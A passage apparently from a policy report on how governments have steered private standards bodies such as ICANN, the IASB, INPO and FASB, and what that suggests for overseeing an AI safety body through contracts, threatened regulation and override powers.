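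NTIA also extended ICANN's existing contract by six months because nobody else was ready to do the work. Mueller (2012), an academic at the Internet Governance Project, condemned the cancellation as a threat to ICANN's independence. NTIA held a new competition, and ICANN won it in July with a revised bid. The new contract required 18 extra pieces of work, including performance standards and a complaints process, compared with eight in the two previous contracts combined.

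The government got more from this than from its letter about .xxx, with less damage to ICANN's reputation. The government had published its requirements in advance, and many of them came from internet users and other governments who wanted ICANN to be more accountable. ICANN could also meet them without reversing a decision about a particular applicant.

### Replacing American control

In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance renewed demands for change, NTIA announced it would give up its role. It asked ICANN to gather proposals from the people who used the naming system. Any plan had to have broad support and keep the system secure and open, and it could not hand control to another government or an intergovernmental organisation. The participants spent more than 26,000 hours on the plan, and NTIA extended the contract by a year while they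 finished. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge refused a request by four states to stop the handover.

The US government used its last piece of leverage, the handover, to get new limits on ICANN's board. Five groups now share powers over the board: the organisations for generic domains, country domains and internet addresses, and the committees for ordinary users and governments. If four of them agree and no more than one objects, they can reject ICANN's budget or dismiss its whole board. Three are enough to remove one director or start a binding outside review. As a last resort, the groups can enforce their decisions in a California court.

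The plan also kept a form of renewable contract. ICANN set up a subsidiary to manage the root directory, and the community that makes policy for domain names can have the subsidiary replaced if it performs badly. The regional bodies that distribute internet addresses have their own agreement with ICANN and can also look for another operator. These arrangements are much harder for one country's politicians to exploit, but they are slower and protect the public less when the groups that earn money from domain names agree with each other.

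Governments mainly advise ICANN. In 2016 their advisory committee had 110 members, and no government official could be a voting director of ICANN. The board may reject the committee's advice. But if no member government formally objected to the advice, the board must try to find a compromise before rejecting it, and rejection takes a 60% vote. One government can therefore deny the others this extra influence by objecting.

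### Two later interventions by public authorities

Since 2016, public authorities have influenced ICANN without a contract. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, announced that it would sell the organisation that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Millions of charities and campaign groups use .org addresses, and many feared higher prices or censorship. The sale, which needed ICANN's consent, would have turned the .org operator from a nonprofit into a business with $360 million of debt.

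California's attorney general supervises the state's charities, including ICANN. In January 2020 the office of Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, asked ICANN for documents about the sale. On 15 April Becerra wrote to ICANN, urging it to reject the sale and warning that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect the nonprofit community. ICANN refused consent on 30 April. Thousands of organisations had also opposed the sale, so the letter may not have been decisive, but ICANN had a strong reason to take it seriously.

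An AI safety body's legal form matters for the same reason. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their powers over charities to obtain safety conditions when OpenAI restructured. They would have less power over a trade association, which exists to benefit its members.

European privacy law changed ICANN's rules by exposing the companies that sell domain names to large fines. ICANN's contracts had required these companies to publish each owner's name, address, email and telephone number. European data protection authorities had objected for years, with little effect. From 25 May 2018, companies that broke the General Data Protection Regulation could be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover, or €20 million if that was higher. Eight days before that date, ICANN's board adopted emergency rules that let companies hide most personal details. ICANN later sued a German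 company to make it keep collecting some of the data, but the courts refused to order the company to do so.

The United States had obtained the opposite promise in the 2009 Affirmation, that the register would stay open to the public. Police and security researchers complained that the new rules made it harder to trace criminals. ICANN could not satisfy both sides, and it yielded to the side that could fine the companies its system depends on.

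### What a government could offer an AI safety body

Governments have several things that an AI safety body needs, most obviously information about threats. A developer may know how well its model answers questions about pathogens, but intelligence agencies know more about which groups want biological weapons and what help they lack. American law restricts much of the information needed to write a realistic test about nuclear weapons. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, to test its models and build a filter for dangerous questions.

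Classified tests also need secure buildings and staff with security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that several federally funded research centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, already have both. The government also steers these centres by contract. An agency sponsors each one for up to five years at a time and must review its work before renewing the agreement.

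Protection from antitrust law may be the most valuable thing a government can offer, because a private body can't get it anywhere else. Suppose three developers agree to keep any model that fails a biological test off the market. If a customer or a smaller rival sued them successfully, an American court could award three times the loss. Existing protections are limited. A 2004 law removes the tripling for standards organisations that notify the government, but not for the companies that take part. The Justice Department can also state in a letter that it doesn't intend to sue, but others still can.

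The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors when national defence is threatened, and the companies then have a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under the agreement. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

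An AI agreement of this kind could cover incident reports and common tests but exclude prices and customers. The government could refuse to renew it unless the body had independent trustees and let outsiders comment on its rules. Companies would value the protection most for agreements that look most like a cartel, so officials would need to check that each agreement served safety.

A government can also easily make official recognition temporary, for instance in public purchasing. Withholding information about threats is a worse way to put pressure on the body. If a government stopped telling the body about a new method of making a pathogen, the body's tests would get worse and the public would be less safe. It makes more sense to share such information with anyone who can use it and keep it secure, and to attach conditions to recognition and antitrust protection.

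### The agreements between developers and government testers

The nearest existing equivalents are the agreements that let government institutes test AI models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The next administration turned the institute into CAISI and then renegotiated those agreements. In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

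NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the current terms. Developers often supply models with some or all safeguards removed, so testers can see what the models could do if someone bypassed those safeguards. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. The companies get advice from people with access to classified information, and the government learns early about upcoming models. But any improvements to the models are voluntary, and the announcement mentions no expiry date, notice period or penalty for withdrawing.

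President Trump's June order added a second voluntary arrangement, for models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency sets a classified threshold, and the government asks developers of models above it for up to 30 days' access before the first release to "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists criticises the order for letting one agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, and for giving no public criteria for choosing the partners. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer cannot easily hold the government to unpublished terms, and the public cannot tell what either side has promised.

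Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. The British government's published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, both from 2025, are not legally binding. Developers cooperate partly because the institute is good at testing. If they did not respect a testing centre, threatening to withhold its services would give a government little leverage. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some people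 think this could bring it more money and influence, while others fear political interference with its findings.

The American government has also interfered with Britain's access to unreleased models. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers not to give the British institute such models, then changed its mind. As with .xxx, a private request was enough to affect an international arrangement, and no published contract limited what officials could ask for. Allied governments will probably remember this episode when deciding whether to trust an American standards body.

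### Where the comparison with ICANN fails

ICANN needed the American government's consent to change the root directory. No equivalent exists for AI. A developer can train, test and release a model without CAISI, and a standards body can publish tests without a government contract. If the planned Standards Authority lost its contract, its members could still sell their models. In the testing agreements, CAISI depends on developers more than they depend on it, because it cannot examine an unreleased model unless a developer provides it.

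American power over the root was also less secure than it looked. The Government Accountability Office concluded in *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016) that the government probably didn't own the directory or the naming system. It did have the right to enforce its contracts with ICANN and Verisign. Network operators around the world used the American directory because everyone else did, and no law stopped them from switching to another. If the government had openly abused its position, they might have switched. That risk may help explain Strickling's restraint over .xxx.

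The government could threaten non-renewal more credibly in AI than it could with ICANN, if it kept an alternative ready. It had no substitute for ICANN in March 2012, but a federal research centre could take over a set of biological tests. The government would need the right to reuse the tests, the past results and the software that runs the tests. The ICANN contracts were unclear about such rights, with several overlapping clauses on data. ICANN maintained that the government had no rights in the software ICANN used to manage the directory, so a successor might have had to build its own.

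An AI contract should settle these rights at the start and require the outgoing body to help its successor for several months. A two-year term might be long enough for the body to recruit good engineers but short enough for officials to respond to a lax test. The contract would bind only the body that signed it, so the government would need some other power over the companies.

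## Threatening regulation if the industry does not act

A government can warn AI developers that it will regulate them if they do not improve their own conduct, even if it has no contract with them and no statute that binds them. Companies often have a reason to respond, because their own rules tend to be cheaper and easier to change than legislation. Lenox describes self-regulation as a potentially powerful way for an industry to forestall government action. However, companies would rather do just enough to remove the threat than adopt the real safeguards the government wants in return for not regulating.

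### Why companies respond to a threat

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assume that people who want stricter rules must organise, learn about the subject and lobby, and will do so only if the rules are worth the effort and expense. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by giving the public part of what it wants in advance.

Suppose strict rules would be worth 50 to the public and a campaign to get them would cost 30. The public would campaign, for a net gain of 20. If companies voluntarily adopt safeguards worth 21, strict rules would add only 29, so a campaign would no longer be worth its cost. The public ends up with 21 instead of 20, and the companies avoid the stricter rules. But if a campaign cost only 10, the companies would have to offer safeguards worth more than 40 to prevent it. A government can therefore get stronger voluntary safeguards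 from an industry by making regulation easier to adopt, for example by hiring experts and drafting a bill before it needs one.

Suppose regulation would cost an industry 100 and the companies think it has a 50% chance of happening, so their expected loss is 50. If regulating themselves would cut the chance to 10%, the expected loss would fall to 10, and they would pay up to 40 for that. If they had thought the chance was only 15% to begin with, they would pay at most 5 to cut it to 10%.

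The threat also has to depend on what the companies do. If legislators seem likely to regulate regardless, and self-regulation would lower the chance only from 50% to 45%, self-regulation is again worth only 5. A government must persuade companies that it will regulate if they do too little and hold back if they do enough. The second promise is hard for a democracy to make, since the next legislature need not honour it. Voluntary safeguards can even make a law more likely by showing legislators what is practical. California and New York, for instance, built their AI laws around safety frameworks that leading developers had already published.

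### Why five companies may do too little

The 40 in this example is what the industry would pay if it acted as a single company. Suppose instead that it consists of five equal companies, each of which would bear 20 of the cost of regulation. Self-regulation costs each company 5, and each one that takes part lowers the chance of regulation by 8 percentage points. If all five take part, the chance falls from 50% to 10%. Each company then saves 8 in expected regulatory costs, a net gain of 3.

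A single company, however, lowers its own expected loss by only 8% of 20, or 1.6, and pays 5 to do so. It does better by leaving the work to the others. If all five reason this way, none of them acts, although all would have gained by cooperating.

A government can change this by threatening each company separately. If a company faces a 10% chance of strict rules when it joins and a 50% chance when it stays out, joining saves it 8 and costs it 5. The government could also announce that it will legislate unless all five join. That gives each company the same incentive as long as it expects the others to join, but a single company can then make the arrangement fail by refusing. Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice suggests that this would be a risk in AI.

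Even when companies cooperate, how much they will pay depends on what regulation would cost them, which may have little to do with the harm they could cause. If adequate safeguards cost 60, companies will not adopt them to avoid a threat worth 40, even if the safeguards would prevent 1,000 in damage to other people. Companies may also choose measures that legislators can easily see. The chemical industry launched Responsible Care when its reputation was falling, and members improved no faster than other firms. Companies can also lobby. If spending 10 on lobbyists lowers the chance of regulation from 50% to 15%, self-regulation is then worth only another 5 to them.

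A government may also turn to voluntary agreements because it lacks the political support to regulate. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that such agreements can be weak tools that governments use when opposition makes environmental taxes impossible. Companies probably know when a government lacks support, in which case the threat of regulation gives them little reason to act.

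### Whether companies keep promises made under threat

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, since people who are already organised can campaign more easily. Companies cut their releases more where membership had grown. This fits the theory, but people who join conservation groups may also boycott polluters or complain to the local factory, so the study cannot cleanly separate the effect of threatened regulation from that of public pressure.

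*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines whether American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for, reported and fixed their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and less likely to if they had poor compliance records.

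Short and Toffel also found that plants followed through more often if they had volunteered without an explicit threat of sanctions. Perhaps threats mostly bring in companies that want to escape attention, while many that volunteer without one already meant to improve. Short and Toffel put more weight on another explanation, that heavy-handed threats can undermine a manager's own sense of obligation. Under either explanation, a government that gets a promise by threatening a company should inspect that company more closely afterwards. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

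### The threat to the accounting board in 2008

In October 2008, European governments used a threat to push the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) into changing its rules within a week. Under its standard IAS 39, a bank had to record investments it held for trading at their market price, so when prices collapsed that autumn, banks had to report the losses at once. American rules let a bank, in rare circumstances, move such investments into a category where it did not have to record every fall in price.

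On 7 October, EU finance ministers called for European banks to be treated the same as American ones and wanted the matter settled by the end of the month. They also welcomed the European Commission's readiness to propose its own measures, according to a Commission press release reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Accounting Standards* (2008). The IASB issued the change on 13 October, after its trustees agreed to suspend the usual consultation. The EU's expert group also skipped public consultation and gave its advice the next day, according to EFRAG's *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*. Member states approved the change unanimously on 15 October.

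The IASB's chairman, David Tweedie, described the episode to the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008) a month later as "a blunt threat to blow the organisation away". The Commission had legislation ready that would have removed the standard's restrictions. Because the Commission could only delete words from the standard, its version would have let banks move investments without controls or disclosure. The IASB's version at least made banks disclose what they had moved and how this affected their results. Tweedie admitted that the IASB's hurried text contained a mistake, which he blamed on the lack of consultation. The magazine CFO reported that he had considered resigning.

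This threat was unusually credible. It came with a specific demand and a short deadline, and the EU had already left out parts of the same standard in 2004. Carrying it out would have done little harm to the Commission but serious harm to the IASB. Accountancy Age's *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change* reports that Tweedie believed another European exception would end the effort to agree common standards with the United States.

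The result was less impressive as public policy. *Fair Value Reclassifications of Financial Assets during the Financial Crisis* (Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske, 2017) examined 302 banks and found that about 40% used the new option. It raised their regulatory capital, the cushion that regulators require against losses, by a total of €19.1 billion at the end of 2008, compared with €137.5 billion from injections of new capital. More than a third of the banks that used the option gained no regulatory capital from it. Until 1 November, banks could backdate the change to as early as July, so they could see which losses they would avoid before deciding. Shares of banks that used the option also became more expensive to trade, mainly those of banks that did not make all the required disclosures.

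The threat therefore changed the IASB's conduct, but mostly for the benefit of banks that wanted to report smaller losses. Stephen Haddrill, who led the Association of British Insurers, told the committee that the Commission was itself under pressure from the French government. A government could threaten an AI standards body in the same way to get an easier test for a national company that had fallen behind. Officials who make such a threat should have to make it publicly and give their reasons, so that others can see whom it would help.

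The IASB's concession also encouraged further demands. On 27 October a senior Commission official asked for three more changes before banks closed their accounts for the year, and the IASB had not replied by the time of the hearing. It had meanwhile agreed with its American counterpart to make future changes together, which The Accountant interpreted as the two boards' refusal to be played off against each other. At the hearing, Russell Picot, speaking for British banks, suggested a fast-track procedure with a shortened consultation. An AI standards body should have such a procedure from the start, because it will often need to change a test quickly for good reasons.

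### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

The American nuclear industry has one of the most demanding private safety bodies. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police each other. Every American company with a nuclear plant is now a member, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

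INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff, including people from other plants, to watch how a plant works. It grades each plant and shows the grades to all the industry's chief executives, so an executive with a bad grade faces the disapproval of peers who could suffer from the next accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses plants. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told E&E News that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

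But INPO lacks the NRC's power to close a plant. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after discovering that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO took its criticism to the company's board, and the two top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, concluded that its authority depended heavily on the NRC. Without a regulator that has similar power, an AI safety body's criticism might have as little effect on its members as INPO's had on Peach Bottom's managers before 1987.

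INPO's methods depend on secrecy. This probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also prevents the public from judging whether INPO is strict. A citizens' group called Retire Nine Mile One complained to a senator that the NRC relied on INPO to monitor plants even though INPO did not have to share its findings and did not let anyone publish its reports. INPO and the NRC now work closely enough that INPO helped prepare the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the United States submits to other countries for review under a nuclear safety treaty.

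Fear of regulation may not be the main reason the industry created INPO. In a blog post, Devanney credits the Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear insurance law that makes every plant operator contribute if a major accident at any plant exceeds the owner's insurance. Devanney also says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. Insurance helps explain why INPO has kept its members, but it is a less convincing explanation for why INPO was created. In 1979 an operator's contribution was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, and Congress didn't raise it substantially until 1988. Another accident might have led the government to close every plant, which would have cost the companies far more, so their fear of an accident was hard to separate from their fear of regulation.

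The threat of regulation mattered less in aviation. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration formed a safety team that studied past crashes and agreed on ways to prevent them. They aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and by their own count achieved 83%. The airlines already wanted fewer crashes, since one airline's crash can frighten passengers away from every airline.

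*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on both industries to argue that bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum can make AI safer by using their members' expertise. The comparison works best for sharing information about accidents and near misses, and is weaker for anything that would slow a company down. In 1979 most nuclear operators were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a plant manager lost little by showing a colleague from another company how the plant ran. AI developers compete directly, and a visitor from a rival would learn things worth a lot of money.

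### How far AI companies kept their promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. Their promises included testing their models for serious dangers, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on safety. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. At the time, legislators and the Biden administration were both considering new rules.

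*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence on each up to the end of 2024. The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information about their models with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

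Companies did best on commitments that suited their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to market the models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the others 41%. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on safety frameworks. But all six members were also among the first seven companies to sign, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' business practices better. Some commitments hardly fitted the non-members, because several of them mainly used models built by others.

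These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they probably understate what some of them did. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights. The scores also don't show whether a company changed anything because of its promise, since Wang and colleagues did not measure what it was doing before. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so it had little means of knowing when to threaten regulation.

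The September 2026 accord adds outside auditors, but they report to each company's board, so the public may still not learn whether the company kept its commitments.

Some companies kept making promises after the threat of federal regulation had faded. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists six companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, that published or updated safety frameworks around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The companies had promised at a summit in Seoul the previous year to publish frameworks by the Paris summit, and missing a public deadline would have been embarrassing. They may also have been preparing for the EU's AI Act. But publishing a document takes little effort, so this is only weak evidence that companies will behave well without a threat.

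Anthropic's promise to pause was a harder test, because keeping it could have been very expensive. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause because its rivals were not bound by similar ones. A developer that pauses alone bears the whole cost, while others can release the same capabilities a few months later. The five companies faced a less severe form of this problem. RAND also doubts that voluntary security commitments are adequate under competitive pressure.

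A threat against Anthropic alone would not have solved this, since it already had the stricter policy. The government would have had to make Anthropic's rivals expect a similar obligation. California's frontier AI law, which took effect the month before, did not create that expectation, because it enforces only what each developer chooses to promise.

### What a new Congress could change

Democrats take over the majority in January 2027. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, hopes they will focus more on consumer protection. Developers may therefore start to take the prospect of federal regulation more seriously than they did after the draft executive order stalled in the summer. In the earlier example, if the chance of regulation rose from 15% to 25% and self-regulation could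 still cut it to 10%, the industry would pay 15 for self-regulation instead of 5.

The effect of this change is limited because the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Bills that have not passed by the end of the current Congress also lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. A majority can still hold hearings and demand documents to find out how well companies have kept their promises. It can also prepare a bill that a later president might sign, and companies that plan years ahead would have to take that possibility into account.

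Some companies may also want a federal law. OpenAI's proposal, for example, would replace state rules on the same risks, and one national rule could be cheaper to follow than several state ones. Legislators cannot pressure a company by threatening a law it is asking for, so they would have to threaten something stricter than the state laws the company hopes to escape, or make relief from those laws conditional on safeguards it would not otherwise adopt.

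The White House task force is due to report around the start of February, soon after the new Congress meets. If the report listed the safeguards the government expected and set a date for checking them, developers would know what they had to do to avoid regulation. If it only gave a general warning to behave responsibly, companies could decide that they already do.

### Telling a threat from other pressures

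AI developers could become more careful in 2027 for several reasons. Customers may demand it, a serious incident may alarm the public, or one company may adopt a safeguard because a rival has advertised it. Timing alone won't show whether a threat of regulation caused the change, since legislators tend to threaten an industry when the public is worried about it.

Changes to safeguards that customers cannot see would be better evidence. A company might announce a safer chatbot to impress the public, but if it also tightens controls on models it uses only internally, just after a draft bill proposes this, the bill is a more likely explanation. Comparing companies would help too. A bill that covered only developers with revenue above $5 billion would put little direct pressure on one with $4 billion, though that company would face much the same public opinion as one just above the threshold.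 If only the larger company changed its practices, and changed back when the bill failed, that would be strong evidence that the threat had worked. The comparison would understate the effect if the smaller company also acted early because it expected to grow.

Documents and testimony can sometimes show directly why a standards body acted. We know why the IASB acted in October 2008 because its chairman told Parliament and the change closely matched what the ministers had asked for. AI companies are unlikely to be so frank unless a legislature questions them under oath.

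Any such test needs a record of what companies were doing beforehand, and the White House did not collect one in 2023. The government could still create one before the new Congress begins its work. CAISI could ask each developer which dangerous capabilities it tests for, who can reach its model weights and how often it has delayed a release for safety reasons, then ask the same questions a year later. If some developers refused to answer, legislators would know to question them first.

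## Overriding a private body's rules and decisions

Besides threatening new laws, a government that supervises a private body can override the body's rules and decisions by blocking, changing or replacing them. This power is useful when a body has written a weak rule or none at all, but governments have also used it to weaken good rules that companies disliked.

### Sending rules back and ordering new ones

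The mildest form of override is to send a rule back. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejects a reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), it must return the standard for more work and cannot rewrite it. This leaves the drafting to engineers, but until they finish, the old rule stays in force, or there is no rule. If an AI supervisor sent back a weak test for biological risks, developers might have no test to pass for months.

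FERC often avoids this problem by approving a standard and ordering improvements at the same time. In 2007 it approved 83 of NERC's first 107 standards and told NERC to change 56 of those 83.

FERC can also order NERC to propose a standard on a subject that NERC has neglected. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The following March, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for protecting important substations from physical attack. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in November 2014 while asking for further changes.

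However, Thomas notes that FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately. NERC's standards normally need the industry's approval in a ballot. In 2010 FERC objected that companies could vote down a standard it had ordered, and it made NERC change its procedures so that NERC's board can now step in when a ballot fails. The board did so in August 2024, after companies had voted down a standard for solar, wind and battery plants. After a technical conference, the industry approved a revised version in a new ballot, and the board adopted it that October. An AI statute that let the supervisor order a rule would also need a way to break the deadlock if developers voted the rule down.

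### Editing and replacing rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a stronger power, because it can add to a self-regulatory organisation's rules or delete parts of them. It must first publish its proposal and hear objections, and the courts can overturn a change that exceeds its authority. In 1988 the SEC changed the stock exchanges' rules to stop listed companies from taking voting rights away from existing shareholders. A federal appeals court struck the change down in 1990 because Congress had not authorised the SEC to regulate how companies divide votes among shareholders. The SEC then persuaded the exchanges to adopt similar rules themselves, which they did by 1994.

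Thomas would combine FERC's power with the SEC's. The supervisor of an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) could request a rule on a particular subject, with a deadline set by statute, and could impose its own rule if the SRO failed to respond adequately. Thomas argues that without such pressure, an SRO would do best to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop.

Suppose a new test would cost developers $10 million if the SRO wrote it, but $30 million if the supervisor wrote a cruder version. If the supervisor could only ask the SRO to write the test, developers would save $10 million by stalling. If the supervisor were certain to impose its own test, stalling would cost them $30 million, so they would want the SRO to write one. But if they thought the supervisor had only a 20% chance of producing a workable test, stalling would cost them $6 million on average, and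 they would still stall. With these figures, the threat works only if developers think the supervisor has a better than one-in-three chance of writing the test itself. The legal power to impose a test therefore gives an agency little leverage if it lacks engineers who can write one.

To stop a politically motivated supervisor from taking over the drafting, Thomas would also limit its edits to subjects listed in the statute, let the public comment on its requests, and require it to give reasons that a court could review. These safeguards seem sensible, though a lawsuit over whether the SRO's response was "adequate" could delay an urgent test by months.

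### Withdrawing recognition and acting directly

A government can also stop recognising the body. Students at American colleges can get federal grants and loans only if their college is accredited by a body that the Department of Education recognises. One such body, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools, had approved colleges in two large for-profit chains that collapsed in 2015 and 2016. The department withdrew its recognition of the council in December 2016, which left more than 200 colleges looking for another accreditor. In 2018, after a judge found that the department had failed to consider relevant evidence, a new administration restored recognition. The following administration withdrew it again in 2022.

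Governments rarely withdraw recognition because doing so hurts everyone who relied on the body, including those who did nothing wrong, and because a new government can reverse it. In AI, developers might have no other body to move to.

The most severe power is to act directly against a company, regardless of what the private body has decided. Thomas would let the supervisor enforce the SRO's rules itself, but expects the supervisor to reserve its limited staff for major violations, such as those that warrant suspending a model. The SRO would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing for a borderline model.

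### The SEC and the oil accounting standard of 1978

The SEC began relying on the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) in 1973, and in 1978 it refused to support the board's standard for oil and gas companies.

After the oil embargo of 1973, Congress wanted reliable figures on American energy production. A 1975 law told the SEC to make sure that oil and gas producers followed proper accounting practices, and allowed it to rely on FASB to develop them. Some companies at the time deducted the cost of a dry well from their profits at once, a method called "successful efforts". Others used "full cost", in which a company spreads the cost of all its wells, including dry ones, over the years in which it produces oil.

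Suppose a company drills ten wells for $5 million each and finds oil in two, which will produce for 20 years. Under successful efforts, it deducts $40 million for the eight dry wells immediately and $500,000 a year for the two good ones. Under full cost, it deducts $2.5 million a year for all ten. Its reported profit in the first year is therefore $38 million higher under full cost.

In December 1977 FASB decided to require all oil and gas companies to use a form of successful efforts accounting. Most of the largest oil companies already used that method, but many smaller explorers used full cost. Those explorers told the SEC and members of Congress that lower and less steady reported profits would deter investors, so they would drill less just when the country wanted more domestic oil. The Justice Department's antitrust staff worried about the effect on competition, and the new Department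 of Energy held hearings on the effect on exploration.

In August 1978, after its own hearings, the SEC said neither method was good enough. It proposed a third, "reserve recognition accounting", under which a company would report the estimated value of oil as income when it found the oil. Until that was ready, listed companies could use either old method. FASB's standard would then have bound only companies outside the SEC's reach, so FASB suspended most of it in February 1979.

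The SEC had a reasonable objection to FASB's choice. Under both old methods, a company that spends $50 million and finds oil worth $1 billion shows only its costs, although investors care mainly about the $1 billion. But estimates of underground oil proved too unreliable for the new method, and the SEC abandoned it in 1981. The SEC never replaced the uniform rule it had overridden, so oil companies can still choose between successful efforts and full cost.

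The decision embarrassed FASB and showed companies that they could appeal its rules to the government, but FASB kept the SEC's recognition. An earlier dispute with the SEC had helped weaken FASB's predecessor, the Accounting Principles Board. In 1963 the SEC refused to enforce that board's rule on a new tax credit, and the board soon gave in. The board had other problems too, and FASB replaced it in 1973.

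Companies tried a similar appeal in the 1990s, when FASB wanted them to count the stock options they gave executives as an expense. In 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge FASB to drop the plan. Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, encouraged FASB to back down, and it did. Levitt later called his advice to FASB his biggest mistake in office. FASB did not require companies to deduct the expense until 2004, after the Enron scandal.

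A small AI developer could argue, as the oil explorers did, that a strict test would help its largest rivals, and it might be right. But a supervisor could give that developer more time or help pay for the test without letting everyone choose an easier test. If the supervisor rejects a test entirely, it should immediately decide which test applies until a new one is ready.

### The fallbacks in the EU AI Act

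The EU AI Act lets the European Commission write "common specifications" to use in place of privately developed harmonised standards. The Commission may do this if the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that does not match the request or does not adequately address fundamental rights. Even then, it may act only if it has not published a reference to a suitable standard and does not expect to do so within a reasonable time.

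The Commission has to consult an advisory forum and get its draft specifications through a committee of member states. Companies that follow the specifications get the same presumption of conformity as they would from following a harmonised standard. Those that don't must show that their own approach is at least as good. The Commission repeals the specifications once it publishes a reference to a harmonised standard on the same subject, so the private bodies can regain control by finishing their own standard.

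The second power covers general-purpose models. The Commission could write "common rules" on how developers should meet their duties if the code of practice was not ready by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate.

The Commission does not appear to have used either power for AI. The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline but were still working, so the Commission would have had trouble claiming that no standard was coming. In October 2025 the bodies agreed to speed up by letting small groups finish the drafts and by skipping a final vote in some cases. The EU also postponed the legal requirements. That was easier than writing specifications, but it let the private bodies' delay hold up the law, which the fallback was supposed to prevent.

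The code of practice passed its assessment on 1 August 2025, one day before the deadline. The prospect of rules from the Commission may have encouraged everyone to finish, but developers wanted the code by 2 August anyway because their legal duties began that day. The Act is less clear about what happens if an adequate code later becomes outdated, which is now the more likely problem.

Common specifications are workable in other fields. In 2022 the Commission adopted them for high-risk diagnostic tests, including those for HIV and hepatitis. Those tests have established measures of accuracy, such as how many infections they miss. The Commission would find it harder to specify how to test an AI model, and would probably need some of the same experts who were already late with the standards.

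### The Fable 5 restrictions

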